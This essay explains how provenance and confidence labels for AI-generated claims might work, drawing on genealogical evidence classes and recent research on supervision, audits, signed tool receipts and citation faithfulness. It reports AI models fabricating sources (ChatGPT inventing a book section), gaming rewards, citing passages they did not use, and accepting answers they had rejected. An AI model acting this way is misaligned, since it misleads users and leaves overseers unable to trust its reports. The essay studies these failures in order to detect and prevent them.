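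The labels do less well at showing which source is better. Leary's piece explains and argues, so it is also an authored narrative. Leary doesn't say whether she was present at the vote, so the information is strictly undetermined. Its label is "authored narrative, undetermined, direct", which looks no better than the label for Selberg's. But Leary's is clearly the better source, because the Board published it within months of the vote. A reader would learn more from a plain citation with the author, publisher and date than from the three classes. Only the minutes of the trustees' meeting would be labeled "original, primary, direct".

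### Where the analogy is weakest

A genealogist can investigate an informant, even one long dead. Hattie Gerwig's age showed that she could not have remembered the birth she testified about, and a researcher can ask whether any witness had a motive to lie. The source of a claim from a model's memory cannot be investigated this way, because training combines text from a vast number of documents into one set of parameters, and normally no record remains of which document each fact came from.

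Asking the model where it learned something does not establish the source, because the model generates that answer too. On the Evidence Explained forum, a user named rp2025 posted a citation template written by ChatGPT, along with ChatGPT's note that it followed a particular section in Chapter 4 of *Evidence Explained*. Mills answered that no edition of her book contained that section or the phrase that ChatGPT had quoted as the name of the citation style. ChatGPT had made up a very specific provenance label.

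A second weakness is that genealogists judge evidence against a precise question and after a thorough search, and the example falls short on both. "When did the Board abandon the term?" is not quite precise enough, because it could refer to the vote in the summer of 1997, the announcement or the publication of the replacement in 2000. The version of the Genealogical Proof Standard that Selberg reproduces also calls for a search for everything that "is or may be pertinent". The model in the example read one article, and its labels would have been the same if it had read a hundred and found that the other ninety-nine disagreed. To come closer to genealogical practice, it would have to attach a list of what it searched and what it found there. That list would apply to the whole answer rather than to any one claim.

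The third weakness is that sources may not be independent. Genealogists have always had to deal with copying, and the Los Angeles Times article warns that some mistakes have been reprinted for generations. The web makes this much worse because copying a page takes seconds and copies often omit their source. Even the small example has this problem. Leary, Selberg and BCG's current web page all connect the change with 1997, but BCG's page lists Leary's article as further reading, and Selberg may well have relied on BCG's publications, so all three probably go back to the Board. That matters little here because the Board is in the best position to know about its own decision, but it would matter more if three web pages gave the same birth date for an ancestor.

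Larger models can use provenance when they have it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) describes tests on 500 invented scenarios that vary the properties of reports and their provenance. On its provenance measure, three 27-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen family scored between 99.8% and 100%. A model with 9 billion parameters scored 89.6%, while models with 4 and 2 billion scored 19.2% and 14.8%. The larger models are therefore more likely to be limited by the web's lack of records of which page copied which than by their reasoning.

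### What a grade tells the reader

The three classes are mainly descriptive, but many readers would like a single grade such as "high" or "low". Whether a grade is informative depends on how often the model gives it to false claims as well as true ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 700 of them true, and grades 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones "high".

| Grade | True claims | False claims | Total | Share true |
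|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 630 | 180 | 810 | 78% |
| low | 70 | 120 | 190 | 37% |
| all | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% |

A claim graded "high" is true 78% of the time, only slightly more often than a claim with no grade. The general formula is:

P(true if "high") = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the share of all claims that are true, a is the share of true claims graded "high", and b is the share of false claims graded "high". If a and b are equal, the formula reduces to p, and a "high" grade gives no information about whether a claim is true, however often the model assigns it.

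"Low" is much more informative in this example, since it cuts the chance that a claim is true from 70% to 37%. A reader who checked only the 190 claims graded "low" would find 120 of the 300 false ones, compared with about 57 if they checked 190 claims at random. The other 180 false claims are graded "high", so the reader is least likely to check them. If readers take "high" to mean "almost certainly true", the grade gives these claims false authority.

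The meaning of the grade also changes with the difficulty of the questions. Suppose the user moves on to obscure ancestors, about whom only 30% of the model's claims are true, and the model grades as before. A claim graded "High" now has a 39% chance of being true, even though the model is no worse at telling true claims from false ones.

If the model in the original example still grades 90% of true claims "high", it can give that grade to at most about 11% of false claims for "high" to mean 95% true. That is far below the assumed 60%.

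The genealogical class "original" is a sign of truth only if it is applied to true claims more often than to false ones, and a developer would have to measure that. Adding "none identified" gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible labels. Estimating the share of true claims under one label to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 checked claims, so testing all 36 labels would take about 3,600. Many labels would be rare, so fewer would be worth testing, but examples of the rare ones would be harder to collect.

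### What genealogists propose for AI output

The genealogist and former trial attorney James Tanner proposed a scale of five grades in *An AI Genealogical Source Reliability Scale and Conflict Audit Framework* (2025), a post on his blog, Genealogy's Star. He designed it mostly for transcriptions of old documents.

| Grade | Name | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verified Primary | A person has compared the transcription with the original image, word for word, and found no differences. |
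| 2 | High-Confidence AI | The text is clearly printed, the AI's confidence score is above 95%, and the facts fit the known timeline. |
| 3 | Probable Draft | The AI has transcribed cursive or archaic script, which is readable but has doubtful passages. |
| 4 | Unverified Lead | The AI has summarised or extracted something without linking it to a line in the image. |
| 5 | Suspected Fiction | The "fact" contradicts established records or has no citation that anyone can verify. |

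The best feature of the scale is that its top grade depends on a check outside the model, by a person who has looked at the image. Tanner's view of unchecked AI output comes partly from his 39 years as a trial attorney. In *The Law Firm AI hallucinations and Genealogy* (Genealogy's Star, 2026), he calls it "almost inconceivable" that a firm would leave its pleadings to AI without substantiating them.

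The 95% threshold is harder to defend. Tanner does not explain why it is 95%, which confidence score it refers to or how to calculate that score. Scores from different systems are not interchangeable, and in Sánchez's chart-reading quiz Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence was above the threshold although its accuracy was well below it. The scale also has a gap, because a clearly printed page with a score of 90% does not fit any of the grades.

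Tanner's terms also differ from Mills's, under which a "Verified Primary" transcription would still be a derivative record. More importantly, a word-for-word comparison shows only that the transcription matches the image. If the neighbour guessed Anna Reid's age, an exact copy of the burial entry would still get Grade 1. The lowest grade, Grade 5 or "Suspected Fiction", covers both claims that conflict with the records and claims that merely lack a citation. The correct name "Noel" would get this grade if the model gave no source. Tanner's instruction for Grade 5, to go back to the physical files and keep the claim out of the family tree, is reasonable in both cases, but the grade's name is too harsh for an uncited claim. Tanner offers the scale as a basis for discussion and notes that no general standard exists yet.

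Steve Little's prompt, *Genealogical Research Assistant v8.5.2c*, comes closer to the three-part label. It gives a chatbot instructions based on Mills's classes and BCG's proof standard. The chatbot is supposed to sort sources, information and evidence into their classes, object when a writer uses "definitely" where the evidence supports only "probably", and grade conclusions as proved, probable, possible or not proved. The prompt also corrects "primary source" to "original source". Genea-Musings (2026), a family-history blog, describes an attempt to use version 8 with Anthropic's Claude.

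This shows that the vocabulary fits into a prompt, but not that a model applies it correctly. Little's prompt also tells the assistant never to fabricate sources, but that instruction cannot guarantee that it won't. Reviewing a person's draft is also easier than labelling the model's own claims, because the model can check the draft and its citations.

Genealogical organisations have been more cautious, and their rules concern the people who use AI. Tanner and Little both helped to write the *Guiding Principles for Responsible AI in Genealogy* (2025) for the Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy, which formed after an ethics panel at the RootsTech conference in 2024. The principles cover accuracy, disclosure, privacy, education and compliance. Under the accuracy principle, genealogists check what AI produces against other records and acknowledge credible sources. Under the disclosure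 principle, they disclose AI use when it "materially influences" the content and the context requires it. The National Genealogical Society adopted the principles in full in May 2025, and other bodies, including BCG, have endorsed them. None of the principles calls for a label or grade on each claim.

In a November 2025 statement, reprinted in its *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogy* (2026), the Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy does ask for labels on pictures. The statement responds to photo "restoration" tools that sometimes alter or invent facial features. It recommends that every image modified or generated by AI carry a visible label and a citation of the original, and that such images be used only as illustrations, never as evidence of identity, time or place. The label records what happened to the image but does not rate it, and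 the rule about evidence applies to all such images equally. This avoids having to calibrate grades, but it treats a slight sharpening like an invented face. The organisations' endorsement covers only the principles, not this statement.

The Board for Certification of Genealogists (BCG) has stricter rules to ensure that it is assessing the applicant, so the rules don't indicate how well a model would do. Sometime between late May and mid-October 2024, the Board announced that work in a new application for certification must be entirely the applicant's own, and that AI may not write, generate, review or proofread it. Applicants may still use AI-powered search, spelling and grammar checkers, and translation tools, except on the document that the Board supplies as a test, which they must transcribe, abstract and analyse without any help from AI.

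The policy still appears to be in force. The Board's announcement of its 2025 application guide, in EOGN's *BCG Releases New Application Guide* (2025), mentions a link to the AI policy but no change to it. The new guide changes the document test by separating the analysis of information and evidence that bear on the question from the discussion of the document's reliability and context. A single grade for a model's claim would merge these two judgments again.

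The Maryland Genealogical Society's *MGS Journal Policy on Use of AI* allows authors to use AI to transcribe records and extract data if they verify the results and disclose the use. They may not use it to draft the text, and every proof argument, correlation of evidence or conclusion about identity must be their own. If the three-part label followed the same division of work, software could suggest whether a document is an original or a derivative, and a person would decide what it is evidence of.

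## Formal results on labels that a model writes about itself

When a model labels its own claim, the label is more text from the same model, so a model that can invent a burial date can also invent the words "from the burial register". Two papers from 2026 study mathematically when anyone could detect a false label. Most of the proofs are short, and the main dispute is whether their assumptions fit real systems.

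### One question in two possible worlds

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) use the example question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" The honest response is to report the study's conclusion in a possible world where the study exists, and to abstain in one where it doesn't.

Their Theorem 1 is about a model whose output depends only on the question. The question is the same in both worlds, so the model gives each response with the same probability in both. Suppose we call it honest if it gives the appropriate response with a probability of at least 1 − ε in each world. Then:

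P(report the conclusion) + P(abstain) ≥ 2 × (1 − ε)

The model can't do both at once, so the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. With ε = 0.1 they would have to add up to at least 1.8. No model can meet the requirement for any ε below 0.5.

The proof is sound, but a real model's output depends on its parameters as well as the question, and those parameters come from text that people wrote in one world or the other. If Dr. Yamamoto's study were famous, a model trained in the world where it exists would differ from one trained in the world where it doesn't. The theorem therefore matters mainly for facts that left little trace in the training data, such as Anna Keller's wedding.

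Retrieval weakens the impossibility result further. A system that searches a database of papers will find the study in one world and nothing in the other, so it can answer in the first case and abstain in the second. The proof then fails at the step that assumes the probabilities are the same in both worlds. Mason and Anand remark that the impossibility holds even for a system that retrieves documents, as long as it outputs only text, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. They later concede that a model with retrieved documents can in theory behave differently in the two worlds, and they restate the impossibility as a limit on what a model can learn, not on what it can do. Their original remark does hold for readers, because someone who sees only a fluent summary of the study can't tell from it whether the study exists.

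### Answers that nobody can afford to check

Theorem 2 adds a supervisor, either a person or a program, who rewards the model's responses and has a limited budget for checking each one. If a check would exceed this budget, the supervisor sees only the question and the response.

Suppose the model responds that the study found faster decay after the age of 60. If checking this takes an hour and the supervisor has five minutes, the supervisor can't tell whether the response is correct or made up, and it earns the same reward either way. Training on this reward then cannot teach the model to give the response when it is correct and abstain when it would be making it up. Mason and Anand add that supervisors tend to prefer a plausible answer to an abstention, which would push the model towards fabrication.

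Adding more judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous judge passed on. This applies to a second model that grades the first model's claims from the text alone, but not to a judge who opens the original documents.

In Theorem 2, Mason and Anand conclude that no learning method can produce honest behaviour in both worlds, but their computer-checked proof establishes only that the two training updates are identical. The remaining step is informal and has a gap, because a model that reads documents receives different input in the two worlds and can learn a general rule from other questions. Developers could use thousands of easy-to-check questions to reward the model for abstaining when a search finds nothing, and that rule might carry over to the Dr. Yamamoto case. The paper also restricts its results to the supervision of deployed systems, an odd restriction for a theorem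 about learning, since people who prepare training data may spend as long as they like on each example.

Even so, the theorem identifies a problem for labels. If nobody has time to check a claim, nobody can tell whether its label deserved a reward. A bare grade such as "high" doesn't make checking faster, because the supervisor still has to investigate the claim to find out whether the grade is right. A label such as "Yamamoto 2021, page 7, second paragraph" might cut the check from an hour to a minute. The supervisor would then have time to do it, and Theorem 2 would no longer apply. The supervisor would also find out if the paragraph didn't exist. ChatGPT's label was specific enough to look up, which let Mills show that ChatGPT had invented a section of *Evidence Explained*.

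Mason and Anand recommend something similar, which they call "provenance binding". Each assertion carries a pointer to its source as structured metadata, because a model can fabricate an annotation in the text. But a model could also fabricate the pointer, as they acknowledge, and a page number in plain text is just as easy to look up. The ease of checking the source matters more than the format, although even an easy check shows only that the source supports the claim, not that the claim is true or that the model got it from that source.

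Labels can also make inferences easier to check. The paper argues that the effort needed to check a text grows faster than the number of claims, because the checker has to work out which claims depend on which. The label "inferred from the certificate and the register" gives the checker that information for Anna's age at her wedding.

### Audits and penalties

Auditors don't have to check every label if the penalty for a bad one is large enough. Let g be the extra reward that a model receives in training for grading a weak claim "high". Let p be the probability that someone audits the label, and L the penalty if the grade proves too high. Overgrading then earns g − pL on average, while an accurate low grade earns 0. Honesty pays when:

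pL > g

If g is 1 point and auditors check 5% of the labels, the penalty has to exceed 20 points.

Exact pointers help because they let auditors check more labels. Suppose an auditor has ten hours for 1,000 labels. At an hour per label, the auditor can check ten, so p is 1% and the penalty has to exceed 100g. At two minutes per label, the auditor can check 300, and a penalty of just over 3.3g is enough.

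Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose they catch a share d of the overgraded claims and wrongly penalise a share f of the claims that deserve a "high" grade. The penalty then has to be large enough to deter overgrading, but not so large that it pays to grade good claims low:

g ÷ (p × d) < L < g ÷ (p × f)

With illustrative values of 10% for p, 90% for d and 5% for f, any penalty between about 11g and 200g would work. If the auditors cannot tell good claims from bad ones, d equals f and no penalty works, which is the situation in Theorem 2. The calculation assumes that training favours the labels with the highest average reward, and that the model labels claims the same way once the audits stop.

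### Confidence and entropy

An alternative that takes fewer resources would be to ask the model how confident it is. Mason and Anand tried this on four open model families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral). They report the result as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect separation of correct and wrong answers would give an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

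The models' AUCs were between 0.28 and 0.36, so a wrong answer usually had higher confidence than a correct one. Confidence was highest for plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name.

Entropy did better. Before a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

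H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. In 800 responses to 200 questions, entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.757.

Using entropy to choose which responses to check gave a modest practical gain over using response length, which anyone can count. With no checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. Checking 30% of them raised the figure to 90.2% when they were chosen by entropy and to 87.6% when they were chosen by length.

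An AUC of 0.28 is also informative, because someone who trusted the less confident answers would get 0.72. That is not much below the figure for entropy, although the two tests did not measure quite the same thing. The text therefore contained useful information here, which makes "text-only" checking look less hopeless than the paper suggests. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which are about particular cases where the text is identical. The paper also describes fabrications as low in entropy in some places and high in others. The four models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading systems.

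The most worrying result for provenance labels is that the entropy signal reversed for citations. Fabricated citations had lower entropy than real ones, apparently because a model can easily generate text in the right format, while the details of a real publication are harder to recall. Software that flagged high-entropy labels would therefore flag real citations more often than invented ones. Mason and Anand dealt with this by checking whether the cited sources existed, which raised the final figure from 90.2% to 91.8%.

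### Rejecting an answer and then using it

A model could also check a claim before grading it. However, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that a model's verdict on an answer may have little effect on whether the model uses that answer.

Twelve open models received logic puzzles that require a true or false value for every variable. These puzzles are hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. In one prompt, the model judged a proposal that broke at least one rule. In a separate prompt, it had to solve the same puzzle after a user or a software tool had supplied that proposal.

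Eleven of the models rejected 90% to 100% of the bad proposals when they could show their working, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. But when asked to solve the puzzles, the models answered with 93% to 100% of the proposals they had rejected. Qwen3-32B rejected all the bad proposals and then gave all of them as its own answers.

The conditions made this more likely. The models had no access to their earlier verdicts, the researchers had disabled the models' "thinking" modes, and the puzzle-solving prompt required an answer without working. The checkers that showed their working were also given only bad proposals, so a model that rejected everything would have appeared to make no mistakes. A separate test of individual rules suggests that most of the models really could check, but their accuracy varied widely.

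The effect was less uniform in physics and molecular biology. Where the models' checking was informative enough to measure, they used 42% to 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected. On circuit and gene-sequence problems, Gemma-4-31B used 93% of the wrong answers when it had to reply at once, but only 21% in the third of trials where it reasoned longest. Models that reason at length before answering may therefore have much less of this problem.

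A model's verdict on a value can also depend on whether it gives the verdict before or after answering. In another experiment, Kawada and Kellis showed Llama-3.1-8B a wrong value for each of 60 problems. Before answering, the model called the value correct 58 times. It used the value in 28 answers, and after answering it called the value correct 29 times. When the researchers altered the model's internal state so that it never used the value, it still called the value correct 58 times before answering, but never afterwards.

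The later verdicts had followed the answers, and a label that a model writes after its answer could do the same. That would be a form of what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The experiment used only one small model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

### Claimed, role-based and authenticated provenance

Kawada and Kellis also distinguish three kinds of provenance. Claimed provenance is any statement in a text about its own origin, such as "my calculator showed 137". Role-based provenance is a message's position in the conversation, such as the slot reserved for a tool's output. Authenticated provenance is an origin that someone establishes outside the text.

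The first two influenced the models even when they were misleading. In arithmetic tests, all nine models accepted wrong answers more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is". The median difference was about 18 percentage points. All nine also accepted more wrong answers from the tool slot than from a user. A false provenance label could therefore make other models, as well as people, more likely to accept a claim.

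The paper proves that nobody can reliably detect such a label from the text if a forger can write the same text. Suppose a message is equally likely to come from the real source or from a forger. The lowest possible error rate for a reader who has only the text is:

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the real source and the forger produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. If real extracts from the burial register always begin with an entry number, forged ones do so 20% of the time, and nothing else distinguishes them, TV is 0.8 and a careful reader will be wrong 10% of the time. Once the forger adds an entry number every time, TV falls to 0 and the reader can only guess.

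A tag made with a secret key avoids this. The software that retrieves the register calculates the tag, a short code, from the text and the key, and a checker who also has the key can confirm it. The model never sees the key. If the key has k bits, a forged tag passes with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ, and the reader's error rate is at most half that, or about 1.5 × 10⁻³⁹ for a 128-bit key.

This protection depends on keeping the key secret and the checker honest. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) tests a different method, in which a model's choice of words carries evidence of its computation. The paper acknowledges that a separately stored, authenticated record would be simpler and stronger where one is possible.

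### Signed receipts

Several developers have built systems of this kind for AI agents, which are models that use software tools. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes one in which the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for every call. The model tags each claim as direct tool output, inference, comparison, outside testimony, absence or ungrounded, and the software then compares the claims with the receipts. If the receipt records three emails and the model reports five, the software flags the mismatch. The tags come from Indian philosophy but closely resemble the genealogical categories.

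Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted scenarios, 1,200 of them with a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false reports that a search had found nothing. The check took less than 15 milliseconds per response. Errors that models make on their own may be harder to catch than planted ones. An empty search result also confirms only that the search found nothing (a negative finding), not that the absence supports a conclusion (negative evidence).

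A valid receipt also doesn't show that the evidence supports the claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used receipts to tie each claim to an exact passage, the version of the source and the run that produced the claim. Their check took half a millisecond and detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to substitute material from elsewhere. But a simple word-matching test of support accepted all 16 claims designed to fool it, and a stricter test still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a separate evaluation. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) notes that, similarly, an unforgeable cryptographic signature does not make the signed statement true.

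*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a system in which the model's own prose has no signing key, so an agent cannot store it in memory as verified fact. In a test, the system blocked all 100 unauthorised attempts to write to memory, but it does not protect against a tool that falsely reports success.

Maxwell also groups copied web pages before counting sources. The software grouped every set of copies when about 15% of the wording had changed, 40% of the sets when about 30% had changed, and none when about 45% had changed. It could therefore stop a reprinted mistake from counting as several independent sources, but not if the copies had been thoroughly paraphrased.

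For Anna Reid, a receipt could show that the model had opened the burial register and that the entry gave her age as 58. It couldn't show whether the neighbour who reported her death knew how old she was, because classifying an informant takes judgment. It also couldn't authenticate a claim from memory, because recall involves no tool call. The software could record only that such a claim has no receipt, and it would record the same for both the remark about Hull and the four invented children.

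## Experiments on labelling claims taken from supplied documents

Labels are easiest to test when the model works from documents that the researchers also have, because they can compare each label with the text it points to. This work grew out of Rashkin and colleagues' standard, "attributable to identified sources", under which people judge whether a document supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues trace the next step to 2022, when researchers proposed replacing the human judges with a model that checks whether one text follows from another.

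A year later, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores an answer's fluency, correctness and citations separately. A survey, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), found nine studies that had reused it. But ALCE's citations only point to a passage, so they don't show whether the model copied the passage, summarised it or drew a conclusion from it. The benchmark's developers prompted models to cite rather than training them to, because they had too little annotated text for training.

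### How GenProve labels a sentence

GenProve, which Wei and colleagues published in January 2026, deals with both problems and is the closest machine counterpart to the genealogical classes. After each factual sentence, the model writes one or more triples. A triple names a document, a sentence in that document and one of three relations:

- Quotation: the answer copies the source sentence, or nearly does.
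- Compression: the answer condenses what one or more source sentences say.
- Inference: the answer states a conclusion that the source sentences support but do not state.

Anna Keller's wedding date would get the triple (certificate, sentence 1, quotation). Her age at the wedding would get two triples, one for the certificate and one for the burial register, both marked "inference".

The relations come from *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which used them to trace finished texts back to their sources. *TROVE* also had an "others" class for cases such as contradiction. Wei and colleagues dropped that class because it was rare and vague.

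The model's training dataset, ReFInE, was built from an existing collection of questions, source documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed triples for each sentence of an answer. Three annotators removed or corrected faulty triples, and three experts then checked that the cited sentences fully supported the answer and that the relation was right. For example, one answer sentence gives the dates when the Disney Channel renewed the series *Bunk'd* and when the new season premiered. The dates come from different source sentences, so the answer sentence has two quotation triples.

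The paper reports 12,540 "instances" for supervised training, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for testing. These figures probably count triples rather than answers, because the dataset's 11,467 tags, at an average of 3.96 per answer, imply only about 2,900 answers. The reported percentages of correctly formatted answers are all consistent with a test set of 658 answers.

### Training and scoring

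Wei and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to reproduce the annotated answers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several answers to each question, a program scored each answer by combining two rewards, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

The content reward matches each sentence the model wrote with the most similar sentence in the reference answer and measures how much wording they share. It then averages over the model's sentences. The provenance reward works in the other direction. It takes each sentence of the reference answer, finds the closest sentence in the model's answer and compares their triples. Precision is the share of the model's triples that are also in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's triples that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

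F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference for Anna's age has the two triples above, and the model writes three:

| Model's triple | In the reference? |
|---|---|
| certificate, sentence 1, inference | yes |
| register, sentence 1, compression | no, the relation should be inference |
| register, sentence 2, inference | no, wrong sentence |

Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 2 × 1/3 × 1/2 ÷ 5/6 = 0.4. The second triple gets no credit even though it points to the right sentence. If the model also got the wedding sentence fully right but left out a third sentence of the reference answer, its average would be (0.4 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.47.

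### GenProve's results

Almost every recent model could write labels in the correct format, but far fewer of the labels matched the reference. The table gives F1 scores (0 to 100) and three human experts' ratings of the labels on a sample of 200 questions.

| Model | Correct format | Provenance F1 | Human rating of labels (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.9% | 17.9 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% | 32.5 | 2.63 |
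| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 42.9 | 3.23 |
| GLM-4.5 | 98.6% | 44.6 | 2.90 |
| GenProve | 99.9% | 51.2 | 3.83 |

The F1 scores exaggerate some of the differences because a triple has to match the reference exactly. If a burial register and a gravestone both gave Anna's date of death and the reference listed only the register, a model that cited the gravestone would score zero for a valid label. This may be why the human experts rated GPT-5 almost as highly as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although GPT-5's F1 was less than half of Gemini's. GPT-5's wording was also further from the reference answers, so it may often have chosen different evidence.

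GenProve also had the advantage of learning the dataset's conventions in training. But the human experts also rated its labels highest, so the improvement was probably real. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may do better without special training.

GenProve usually found the right document, with an F1 of 92.4 when only the document had to match, so most of its errors were in the exact sentence or the relation. Inference was the hardest relation. Human experts gave GenProve 4.16 for quotation, 2.57 for compression and 1.94 for inference, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 0.16 for inference. A model scored zero if the reference used a relation and the model didn't, so one that labelled every inference as compression would do very badly.

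Wei and colleagues also retrained the model with parts of the method removed. The next table shows how this affected the labels, how much wording the answers shared with the reference (measured by ROUGE-L), and an overall rating by another model.

| Training | Provenance F1 | Shared wording | Overall rating (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 50.5 | 56.1 | 2.62 |
| Both rewards added | 51.2 | 57.3 | 3.14 |
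| Provenance reward only | 60.3 | 38.7 | 2.71 |
| Content reward only | 24.7 | 36.9 | 2.20 |

Supervised training produced nearly all the gain in F1, from 32.5 to 50.5, and reinforcement learning with both rewards added less than a point. Rewarding only provenance raised F1 to 60.3 but made the answers much less like the reference. A developer who judged a system only by its labels would have chosen this version despite its worse answers.

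Surprisingly, rewarding only content also reduced the shared wording. This may be because the content reward averages over the sentences the model writes, so a model can score well by writing one safe sentence and omitting the rest. The provenance reward penalises omissions because it averages over the reference sentences.

### Relations compared with genealogical evidence

Quotation and most compression resemble direct evidence, and inference resembles indirect evidence. The match is imperfect because a relation describes how the model got a sentence from its source, while genealogists class evidence as direct or indirect according to the question being asked. If a model copies "Sally 73" from Jefferson's list, the relation is quotation whatever the question, but the entry is direct evidence on one question and indirect evidence on another.

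GenProve's triples also leave out most of what a genealogist would want to know, including whether a document is an original or a copy, whether the informant had firsthand knowledge, and whether two documents share an origin. A burial register and a web page that copied it would produce two quotation triples, which would look like two confirmations. GenProve has no label for claims a model makes from memory, because every factual sentence is assumed to have a source among the documents.

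The relations are also hard to apply consistently. Zhu and colleagues had more than one annotator label a tenth of their examples and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. Kappa was 0.60 to 0.74 for choosing the source sentences but only 0.49 to 0.62 for choosing the relation.

Models had the same difficulty. Even when a search tool first picked out likely source sentences, GPT-4o correctly labelled only 299 of 672 inferences and called 311 compressions. This mistake is a problem for readers because an inference needs more checking than a summary. A scheme with only two relations, "stated in the source" and "worked out from the source", would avoid the confusion between quotation and compression, but models could still label inferences as stated in the source.

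### Whether the model used the document it cites

A model can score well on GenProve's test even if it took the answer from memory, so its citations may be correct but not faithful. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the documents should not change a faithful citation, as long as the answer stays the same.

To test this, they gave Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, five passages for each question. They took a short phrase from a statement in its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked again. The phrase alone doesn't support the statement, so the model had no good reason to cite that passage. Among answers that repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had already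 cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on smaller models and added a control in which they planted nothing. In the control, passages that the first answer had already cited somewhere were cited again in 100% of cases. This undermines results like the 55% figure, because anyone who counts citations anywhere in the answer would mistake these repeat citations for an effect of the planting.

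Planting four words in relevant but uncited passages had a smaller effect than in the original experiment, and the control rate was zero. Qwen2.5-7B moved its citation to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set drawn from the web. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

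This example also shows a weakness of the test. The cartoon passage already mentioned the Joker, so the added words made it appear to support the answer somewhat, and the model may have used it to answer. A moved citation shows that the model is easily misled about which passage supports its answer, but it doesn't show that the model answered from memory.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None was clearly more faithful than the original, and one was slightly worse. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely. Developers who want faithful citations will probably have to reward them directly.

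In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found similar evidence inside Llama-3.1-8B. They swapped the model's internal values between runs to find the components that determine whether it adds a citation. These components relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same person or thing appears in both the answer and the passage.

The altered dates that Abbas and colleagues used test faithfulness more directly. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of claims that came from memory tended to rise with the model's size, reaching 13.3% for the largest model, at 14 billion parameters. More usefully, in about a quarter of cases that model gave the altered date, stated the date it remembered and objected that the passage seemed wrong. A genealogist would report conflicting records in much the same way, and a label that allowed only one origin per claim would lose this information.

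The paper also reports that a standard support checker could not tell whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. It argues that no such checker could, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, but in the experiment the researchers had removed the original date from every passage, so a good checker should have noticed that the passages contradicted the claims from memory. The failure also shows that the checker was poor at comparing dates.

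A better signal came from comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the date with and without the passages. It separated the two kinds of claim with an average AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. But this was not good enough for flagging claims automatically if a false alarm is as bad as a miss. Suppose missing a claim from memory is c times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound citation, and a share p of the flags are correct. Flagging is worthwhile when the benefit of the correct flags exceeds the cost of the wrong ones:

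p × c > 1 − p, or p > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, flagging is worthwhile only when more than half the flags are correct, and the best result was 45%. If a miss is five times as bad, 17% is enough. With that weighting, flagging about a third of the claims reduced the combined harm from misses and false alarms by 46% for the largest Qwen model. Whether a "possibly from memory" label is worthwhile therefore depends on how much a false alarm inconveniences the reader, who often loses only the time it takes to open a document.

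### Whether models can grade evidence

Medicine offers the best tests of grading because it has established scales. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open models to grade the evidence for medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Six couldn't give usable grades without examples. The other 16 had a median accuracy of 22%, slightly worse than random guessing, and their grades barely correlated with the correct ones.

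A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity did better, with an accuracy of about 47%. However, always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. The classifier ranked claims by strength of evidence better than chance, but mostly by picking up on their wording, and this did not carry over to other grading systems.

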